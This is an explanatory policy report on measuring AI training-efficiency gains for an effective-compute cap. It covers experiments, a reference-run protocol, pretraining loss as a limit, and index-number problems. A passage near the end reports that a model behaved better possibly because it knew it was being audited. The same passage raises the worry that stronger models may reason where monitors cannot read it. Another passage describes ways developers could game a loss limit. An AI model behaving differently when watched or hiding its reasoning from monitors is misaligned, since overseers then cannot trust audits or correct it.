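The experiments also missed some gains that were still being made in 2025. Gundlach's team relied on other people's work to estimate the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which it put at 2-fold at most. Forethought cites two studies that estimate much larger gains, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP, and still growing with compute. The team also didn't vary the training data.

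### Data against model design

Patel and Han, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was OLMo 2's. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from a far larger web crawl and was filtered much more elaborately to remove poor text.

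Patel and Han used five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and at each one they searched for the best balance between model size and amount of text. For the main comparison, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Loss was unsuitable because which texts a model predicts well depends on the dataset it was trained on. To find a multiplier, they took the score of the older recipe or dataset at a given budget and looked for the smallest budget at which the newer one reached it.

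At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold and six years of better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold, or 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold a year. When Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year (1.49 to 1.65, one standard deviation either way), or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores at one budget. But the gains evidently overlap a good deal when measured in compute, which is the measure that matters for a cap.

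Some individual results are odd. The NeoX recipe did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe at 10^19 FLOP, although it had done better at smaller budgets and reached a lower loss. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes patents and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because familiarity with ordinary English prose helps on the benchmarks. Patel and Han warn that their multipliers depend on which recipe and dataset they chose to represent each year.

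Data improvements may account for a smaller share of the gains at 10^24 FLOP. Filtering out poor text helps a small model because it has little capacity, whereas a large model can absorb nearly all the text. Heavy filtering can even hurt a large model by leaving so little text that it must train on the same pages many times. Model improvements could be worth more at scale than the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment suggests, since many of them are meant to keep very large training runs from failing.

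The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides another comparison, with the data held fixed. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips, and they document every record. Some of the winning techniques work only at that model size. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach estimates from the records and the original GPT-2 that the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. This estimate, like Patel and Han's 1.57, is far below the 3-fold to 60-fold rates that other researchers derived from released models. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that either method is wrong, because these small experiments leave out post-training, learning from the outputs of larger models, and anything that helps mainly at scale.

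### Tuning both sides equally

Every training method has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training starts. The inventors of a new method usually spend weeks tuning it, then compare it with an old method on default settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined ten optimizers, including several whose inventors had reported speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over the standard one, AdamW. Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and its competitors carefully and found that the best was up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters.

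Gundlach's team ran into the same difficulty with the LSTM. Its published settings included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising a small dataset. Without dropout, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On a scaling curve like the one the team found for transformers, an improvement of that size would take more than four times the compute, so keeping this one setting could have distorted the measured gain by as much as several real inventions contribute. The team acknowledges that undiscovered better settings for the old designs could shrink the measured gains further.

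Tuning the old recipe badly makes A too high and the physical cap too low, as a wasteful starting model does. Tuning the new recipe badly has the opposite effect.

### A protocol for the technical body

At the reference date, the body would freeze one complete recipe: the code, the model's design at each size, the tokenizer, the rules for choosing hyperparameters, and a stored copy of the training data. It would train this recipe at several sizes up to 10^24 FLOP and keep the results. Because the recipe never changes, the body would need to make the full-size run only once. It would then make occasional small runs to check that new chips or software haven't altered the results.

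Each year the body would choose a challenger, the most efficient training recipe it can obtain, and find how much compute the challenger needs to match the full-size reference run. If it needs 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, A is 3 and that figure becomes the new cap. The test doesn't require a model more capable than the agreement permits, because the reference run has exactly the permitted effective compute and the challenger only has to match it.

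The body could measure the effect of data separately by training both recipes on the frozen data and on a dated collection from the current year, which makes four combinations. The runs on frozen data isolate the effect of the training method, while those on current data show what a developer would actually gain. If Patel and Han's result holds at larger scales, a body that used only frozen data would miss most of the progress. *DataDecide* (2025) is a useful example. It trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets so that other researchers could test how well small models predict which data will work best for larger ones.

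The body should publish its tuning budget before it starts and give each recipe the same number of trial runs. Gundlach's team tested learning rates at four or more model sizes, first in coarse steps and then in finer ones, and fitted a trend to predict the best rate at other sizes. The body could also publish the reference recipe and reward outsiders who find better settings for it. They would not be allowed to change the method itself, because the reference could then gradually take on newer techniques.

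Repeating runs helps distinguish real gains from luck. Two runs of the same recipe give slightly different results if they start from different seeds, the numbers that determine a model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, two of the older agents appeared to make progress, but the improvement disappeared when METR reran their final versions. Three seeds per size would be a reasonable minimum, except for the largest runs, where one may have to do.

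Finally, the body needs to run the comparison at several scales, such as 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, to see whether the multiplier changes with compute. If the cap falls below the largest of these, the new method's runs have to be made smaller to stay under it.

### What the runs would cost

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 690,000 chip-hours. With 1,000 chips, it takes 29 days. (Scher and colleagues' estimate for 16 H100s implies about 10^15 operations per second for each chip, which would cut the time by 60 per cent.)

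According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The full-size run costs $1.9 million at the lower price and $2.5 million at the higher one. The table prices one possible first-year programme at the lower rate.

| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost (rounded) |
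|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning two recipes, each with 30 runs at 10^21 FLOP and 10 at 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 180,000 | $0.5 million |
| Four combinations of recipe and data, with three seeds each at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 | 930,000 | $2.5 million |
| Full-size reference run | 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.9 million |
| Matching run with the new recipe, if the gain is 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^23 | 230,000 | $0.6 million |
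| Total | 2.9 × 10^24 | 2.03 million | $5.6 million |

The programme would use 1,000 chips for about 85 days and cost $7.2 million at the advertised price. In the second year, the body could reuse the old recipe's results on frozen data, which would cut the cost to around $2.4 million.

Salaries and failed runs would add to the cost. METR estimates that each further 1 per cent improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun takes about 16 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $2,500. Removing a 10 per cent disadvantage in tuning might therefore cost $25,000 in labour at that scale. It would be more expensive on large models, because a single trial at 10^23 FLOP costs $190,000, while a NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes. Even so, cost is unlikely to stop governments from running these comparisons.

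### What reference runs can miss

A full-size reference run removes most of the extrapolation that weakens the published experiments, but the body still has to choose which new method to test, and it would probably screen candidates at small scale. Small-scale results can greatly understate a method's advantage. The transformer's advantage was 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP, but Gundlach's team projects a several-hundred-fold advantage for frontier runs. Some future method might even look worse than the old one at 10^21 FLOP and better at 10^24. The body can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong method by testing a few promising candidates at larger sizes.

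Secrecy is harder to overcome with money. Patel and Han could train models only with public recipes, and a technical body without access to developers' private methods would have the same limitation. Its multiplier would be the gain from the best recipe it could obtain. That may be well below the gain leading developers already get, in which case those developers could lawfully exceed K.

The protocol's largest omission is post-training, since it compares pretrained models. No one has yet published a clean curve of efficiency gain against compute for reinforcement learning. Forethought says such an experiment is difficult partly because a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce those successes, so reinforcement learning may hardly work on small models. It also comes after many other stages, each with choices that affect the result. Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Gundlach's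 team, estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to about a 10-fold gain in pretraining compute. Reference runs that stopped after pretraining would have missed this gain.

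## Can pretraining loss serve as the common yardstick?

Pretraining loss is attractive to a technical body because it falls smoothly as compute grows, it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before post-training starts. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a basis for limits that the leading developers would share. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer argued against relying on it. Both released loss figures that companies normally keep secret, so outsiders can now compare loss with what the finished models can do.

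### Converting loss into compute

To work out effective compute from a loss, the body needs the scaling law of the reference year's methods, L = L₀ + a / C^b. Solving it for compute gives

E = (a / (L − L₀))^(1/b)

E is the compute the reference methods would need to reach loss L. Dividing E by the FLOP the developer used gives A.

Because b is small, 1/b is a large exponent. Suppose a reference model and a new model each took 10^24 FLOP to train, and the new model's removable error, L − L₀, is 10 per cent lower. The new model's effective compute is then (1/0.9)^(1/b) times the reference model's. If b is 0.05, this factor is about 8, and the cap of 10^24 FLOP has to fall to 1.2 × 10^23. If b is 0.15, the factor is about 2, and the cap falls only to 5 × 10^23. Both values of b are illustrative.

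The body also needs L₀, which nobody can observe. Researchers infer it from how the curve flattens in their largest runs, and errors in that estimate matter more as a model's loss approaches L₀. A fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.76 cuts the removable error by 8 per cent if L₀ is 0.3, but by 20 per cent if L₀ is 0.6. With b at 0.1, effective compute rises 2.3-fold in the first case and 9-fold in the second.

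A body that has made a full-size reference run can avoid most of this by having the new recipe match that run's loss, since equal losses need no conversion. The formula is for cases where the body has only a finished model and its loss.

It also shows that a limit on loss can be the same rule as a limit on effective compute. If the reference recipe reaches a loss of L_K with 10^24 FLOP, then forbidding effective compute above 10^24 FLOP means forbidding any loss below L_K. A loss limit would need no yearly revision, since a developer with better methods would just reach it with fewer FLOP. But inspectors would have to run the model to check its loss, while they can estimate FLOP by monitoring chips.

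### What OpenAI published

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, disclosed the losses of OpenAI's base models (models as they come out of pretraining) going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors of text. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because text that a model predicts well takes little space to store. On this view, loss tracks general ability, including abilities nobody has thought to test yet. Pachocki accepts that the figures will help OpenAI's competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

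*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length, and it is fairly loose. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to some concrete standard. Further limits would follow. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732.

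Two days later, METR published its analysis. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines, meeting in February 2026, to the losses OpenAI had measured for the 13 models on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would need about two and a half months to get from a loss of 0.732 to the top of Pachocki's range, and about four months to reach the bottom.

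The loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Without a fitted scaling law for OpenAI's code, converting this drop into effective compute requires guessing L₀ and b. The table gives the rise in effective compute for a few guesses.

| Assumed L₀ | b = 0.05 | b = 0.10 | b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31-fold | 5.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.3 | 220-fold | 15-fold | 6-fold |
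| 0.5 | 6,200-fold | 79-fold | 18-fold |

The largest figure is nearly 2,000 times the smallest. An L₀ of zero is unrealistic, since it would mean the code was perfectly predictable, but the record contains no basis for choosing among the other values.

Even the right figure would only give E, and A also depends on C. OpenAI plotted loss against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart but wanted to see it with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which is what a technical body would need.

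The gap matters most for the long flat stretch of the chart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The chart would look the same whether or not OpenAI's pretraining methods improved much in that time. If both base models took the same compute, the methods hardly improved. If GPT-5.2's took a tenth as much, they became about ten times as efficient.

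### Why did the loss start falling faster?

One worrying explanation is that AI systems are now speeding up pretraining research. If so, the faster decline might continue, and a cap based on earlier rates of progress would soon be far too loose.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's graph bends at almost the same date. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated in the meantime, and made several larger runs with chips it already had. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR's report for leaving it out.

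If gw is right, the 2026 slope is a poor guide to 2027. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year, well under half the recent rate. A body that re-measured A every year would not have to determine what caused the bend, but it would have to accept years of little change followed by a sudden large cut in the cap. OpenAI also did not publish the record until about nine months after the bend.

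The bend could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. The blog doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The new tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large and tends to cut text into fewer, longer pieces, which are individually harder to predict. An uncorrected change would therefore hide some of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but it could not produce a bend in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

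Ord's more specific objection is that OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers now train models on much more code. So loss on code could fall quickly without much change in general ability.

Anthropic's figures, measured on different data, offer a partial check. They come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. The fullest account of them is a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for the best internal model by November, a rate of about 0.04 a year.

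That is an acceleration, but a much milder one than OpenAI's. About half of the fall since April comes from models that Anthropic has not released, because its best released model, Fable 5.2, is at 0.237. Techkoll reports that METR also found Anthropic's acceleration less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's account of a backlog at OpenAI reasonably well, though it doesn't rule out that AI-assisted research contributed at both companies.

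### The same loss with very different scores

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The first objection to using it as a limit is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The table lists both companies' losses with two capability scores, one from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and one from the public index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the public index's scores and intervals.

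| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Public index (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed by definition) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
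| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first four losses are OpenAI's and the last three Anthropic's, and the two sets are not comparable with each other.)

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. They score far above GPT-4o although the three losses are practically the same. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 and a clearly lower score, and the public intervals for the two don't overlap. A limit anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. The Claude comparison is less clear-cut, since the public interval for Claude 3.6 Sonnet includes 130 and slightly overlaps the one for 3.7 Sonnet. But the whole interval for 3.7 Sonnet lies well above 3.5 Sonnet's 130.

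Pachocki's side can partly answer that GPT-4.5 never received o3's reinforcement learning. With it, GPT-4.5 might well have overtaken o3, because it is the better base model. Loss would then be a fair measure of a base model's potential. But the parties to a cap on training compute also want to know how capable the finished model is. A developer who goes from GPT-4o to o3 has built a much more capable model, yet an A based on loss would barely change.

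Another weakness is that loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lowest perplexity isn't always the most accurate. Suppose one model always ranks the correct token first but gives it a probability of only 0.4, for a loss of 0.92. Another gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 three times out of four and 0.1 the fourth time, when it prefers a wrong one. Its loss is lower, at 0.58, although it is right only 75 per cent of the time. Real models are rarely so lopsided, and the problem is probably minor across large gaps in loss, but it could matter across the small gaps that the conversion formula magnifies.

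### Comparing losses between developers

Davidmanheim's main complaint is that tokenizers differ between companies. Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so Anthropic's models get a lower loss per token for the same quality of prediction. Under a shared limit on loss per token, they would seem much closer to the limit than OpenAI's models. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was easy.

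Correcting for differences between tokenizers, at least, is easy. If one model's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens and its average loss is 0.8 per token, the total loss is 200. If another model's tokenizer cuts the same passage into 400 tokens and its average loss is 0.5 per token, the total is also 200. Dividing the total by characters instead of tokens gives 0.2 for both models, so they predict the passage equally well.

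The choice of text is harder to adjust for. Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, so OpenAI's 0.761 and Anthropic's 0.237 cannot be used to tell which company is ahead. A technical body would have to test every base model on the same text, which would have to be newer than all the models' training data and kept secret so that nobody could train on it.

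### Raising the loss on purpose

Once the law limits how low a model's loss can go, developers benefit from a higher measured loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (late November 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur.

Milder tricks work on the same principle. A developer could alter a model's output so that 5 per cent of the probability is spread evenly over all possible tokens. The model would still rank tokens in the same order, but its loss would rise by about 0.05, equal to four months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate. An inspector with access to the probabilities could probably detect and reverse this change.

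Kaplan's examples are harder to police because they are ordinary engineering choices. According to 机器之心, he believes that such choices could make the loss look worse without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which brings a last drop in loss, and they could change how they do this. They could add other training objectives to next-token prediction, or switch to text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once and doesn't use the standard loss. They could also let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text.

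This can happen without anyone cheating. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by letting it rise. But to lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors can catch a lie more easily.

Forum readers disagreed about how serious the problem is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a developer could surely raise perplexity easily while barely harming the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible metrics are easier to game, but agreed that sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. Keeping the test text secret addresses such sabotage but does little about the engineering choices on Kaplan's list.

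### How much progress continues at a fixed loss?

Both of them also objected that a limit on pretraining leaves post-training unrestricted. Kaplan expects developers to respond by applying much more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. Developers might even move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where a pretraining limit wouldn't apply to it. The body would then have to decide how to count that computation.

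Kaplan thinks this shift could make models more dangerous as well as harder to measure. Anthropic put four models through post-training at about the same time and scored them for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, in which lower is better. The score improved with the strength of the base model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the weakest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan agrees that this is a risk but considers unrestrained reinforcement learning a larger one. Kaplan would keep loss only as an early warning, alongside capability scores for finished models and other measures.

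Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a loss limit would not restrict. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models, each with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and an available base model. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov computed each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, adjusted it for the tokenizer, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the index score from the loss and the release date.

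The formula accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score rises by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at a fixed loss is 52 per cent as fast (35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Three years at 6.9 points a year would roughly equal the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, with no improvement in the base model's loss.

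The result hardly changed when Ivanov used web text or a miscellaneous mix instead of code, which somewhat weakens Ord's objection, at least for open models. Restricting the data to a single developer changed the estimate more, though 52 per cent always stayed within the error bars. Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models. The result also comes from a period when nobody was limiting loss. Under a cap, developers would put more of their effort into post-training, which could raise the figure above 52 per cent. But post-training might run into diminishing returns if base models stopped improving.

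The history of the public index gives more reason to expect that loss and capability do not always move together. Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the best score to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist attributes that acceleration to OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both accelerations. Neither coincides with the bend in OpenAI's loss in February 2026, and METR found no break then in either Epoch AI's index or its own.

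METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December 2026, in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Capability indices let a model write at length, so a model that improves at using those extra tokens scores higher even if its loss does not change. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between the two abilities. A technical body with access to the models could test this hypothesis by scoring them at several fixed limits on output length. If the explanation is right, scores under the tightest limits should follow the loss most closely.

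## Why does one pair of methods yield several different efficiency figures?

A technical body could measure two training methods perfectly and still not get a single efficiency multiplier, because a new method may save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one, or help far more with mathematics than with code. Each comparison has its own correct answer, but the cap needs one value of A. Economists call this the index-number problem. It also arises in measuring inflation, because prices don't all change in the same proportion.

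### Old baskets and new baskets

Suppose a household buys 60 loaves of bread and 40 phone calls in one year, at $1 each. The next year, bread costs $1.20 and a call costs 25 cents, and the household buys 60 loaves and 160 calls. The first year's basket cost $100 and would cost $82 at the second year's prices, a fall of 18 per cent. The second year's basket cost $112 and would have cost $220 at the first year's prices, a fall of 49 per cent. People buy more of whatever has become cheaper, so the second year's basket gives more weight to the largest price cuts.

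Economists call the old-basket calculation a Laspeyres index and the new-basket calculation a Paasche index. With p for prices, q for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the two years, the formulas are

Laspeyres = Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀

Paasche = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁

Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, call these two formulas equally plausible and suggest an evenly weighted average when someone needs a single figure. Their preferred average is the Fisher index, the square root of Laspeyres times Paasche, which gives a fall of 35 per cent here. The Fisher index passes the time reversal test, meaning that a calculation from the second year back to the first gives exactly the reciprocal. The Laspeyres and Paasche indices both fail it. (Erwin Diewert also led the drafting of the theory volume of the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), which six international agencies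 produced jointly.)

Most of these ideas have a counterpart in the measurement of training efficiency:

| Price statistics | Training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Price of a good | Compute needed to reach a given result |
| Basket of goods | The tasks and sizes of training run in the comparison |
| Fall in the price index | Rise in A (a fall to one third is a multiplier of 3) |
| New good | An ability that the reference year's methods did not produce |
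| Discontinued good | A saturated benchmark |

### One method at two scales

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in training runs of 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold in runs of 10^25 FLOP. If developers trained at the smaller scale before the invention and at the larger scale after it, the Laspeyres figure is 1.1 and the Paasche figure is 4. The Fisher average is √(1.1 × 4), or about 2.1.

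None of the three is right for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the advantage grows by the same factor, about 1.3, with every tenfold increase in compute. In a run of 10^24 FLOP the new design then has a multiplier of about 3.1. But once the body lowers the cap, nobody may use the new design in a run that large, and in smaller runs its advantage is smaller. The correct cap C has to satisfy

C × A(C) = 10^24

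where A(C) is the multiplier in a run that spends C FLOP with the new design. The solution is a cap of 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, where the multiplier is about 2.8. The table shows what happens if the body uses one of the other figures instead.

| Multiplier the body uses | Physical cap (FLOP) | Effective compute at that cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (old scale) | 9.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 (Fisher average) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
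| 2.8 (scale of the new cap) | 3.6 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 4 (new scale) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.6 × 10^23 |

Price statisticians average the two baskets because they have no reason to prefer either year's purchases. The cap determines how large a run anyone may make, which gives the technical body a reason to prefer one scale. The technical body can also find C by matching the new recipe to the full-size reference run, without assuming anything about how the advantage grows.

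The relevant scale falls with the cap. After two years of 3-fold gains, the body has to test new methods in runs of only about 10^23 FLOP. In Davidson's example, extended in the same way, the mixture-of-experts design has a multiplier of 2.4 at 10^23 FLOP and 1.8 at 10^22. If the body kept using a figure from larger runs, it would cut the cap too far.

Other methods change in the opposite direction. Filtering out poor text helps small runs most, and a paper cited by Forethought found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all, so filtering would become more valuable as the cap came down. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

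### Measuring more often

Davidson examines whether AI systems could rapidly improve their successors using a fixed stock of chips. Forecasts of this depend on estimates of past efficiency gains, which growth in compute could have inflated.

In another made-up example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, a gain of about 3.3-fold. If the company uses the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, so the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that rumours of 10-fold yearly gains come from calculations at the larger scale.

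Davidson nevertheless thinks the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and their training runs don't grow much in that time. The two figures in the example differ by a factor of 1.33. If better methods and extra compute arrived steadily and the company measured four times a year, they would differ by a factor of about 1.02 each quarter and about 1.07 over the whole year.

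The same reasoning applies when training runs are shrinking. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year and the body revises the cap annually, each revision removes two thirds of the permitted compute. Quarterly revisions remove about 24 per cent each, so a multiplier measured at the existing cap is still nearly right at the next one. However, frequent measurement does not reduce the differences between tasks.

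### The same models on different tasks

In September 2026, Magic, a startup building coding models, published a large set of such differences in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, which compares Magic's pretraining recipe with those of several open-weight models. Magic measured loss in bits per byte, which removes the effect of different tokenizers. It then fitted a scaling law to its own runs and used it to estimate how much compute its recipe would need to match each open model's loss. The table gives the resulting multipliers for DeepSeek V4 Pro and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

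| Held-out text | Gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gain over Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48× | 47× |
| Recent research papers | 45× | 35× |
| Worked solutions to private mathematics problems | 127× | 15× |
| Geometric mean of the three | 65× | 29× |

Dividing 10^24 by the DeepSeek figures gives a cap of 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP if the body tests on papers and 7.9 × 10^21 if it tests on mathematics. With Nemotron as the reference, mathematics gives the loosest cap, 6.7 × 10^22, and code the tightest, 2.1 × 10^22. So the body can't even count on one kind of test always being the strict one. (These caps are only illustrative, because the open models took several times 10^24 FLOP to train and the gains could be different for a smaller reference model.)

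The gain varies just as much between narrower categories. When Magic divided the research papers by subject, its gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 21-fold on mathematics papers, 29-fold on physics, 48-fold on engineering and 120-fold on computer science. Much of this pattern is probably due to Magic choosing its training data to make a model that is good at coding and AI research. It fitted scaling laws for 167 domains, including some it deliberately neglects, such as local news and sport. A body that tested only on computer science papers would set a cap nearly six times lower than one that tested only on mathematics papers.

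The efficiency figure also depends on the type of average. Dividing one column of the table by the other gives a rough comparison of the two open models. NVIDIA's recipe appears to be 1.02 times as efficient as DeepSeek's on code, 1.29 times on papers and 8.5 times on mathematics, and the ordinary average of these ratios is 3.6. If the division is reversed, DeepSeek's recipe is 0.98, 0.78 and 0.12 times as efficient as NVIDIA's. Those ratios average 0.62, which implies that NVIDIA's recipe is 1.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek's.

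The geometric mean gives 2.2 in both directions. According to Diewert and Shimizu, the economist Irving Fisher showed in 1922 that the ordinary average of price ratios is biased upwards, and urged statistical agencies not to use it. Using the ordinary average for A would make the cap too low.

An equally weighted geometric mean still treats every test as equally important. Price statisticians can weight goods by how much people spend on them, but the technical body has no comparable data for weighting mathematics against local news, so the parties to the agreement have to choose the weights. If they were mainly worried about AI systems that do AI research, they might give half the weight to mathematics and a quarter each to code and papers. The gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro would then be 77-fold instead of 65-fold, and the gain over Nemotron 25-fold instead of 29-fold. The parties would be wise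 to agree on the weights before anyone knows the results, because each choice favours some developers over others.

### New abilities and retired tests

A basket also goes out of date as shops replace old products with new ones. Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, reports that in many economies 2 or 3 per cent of the prices that statisticians track disappear each month. At that rate, a fifth to a third of the sample is gone within a year.

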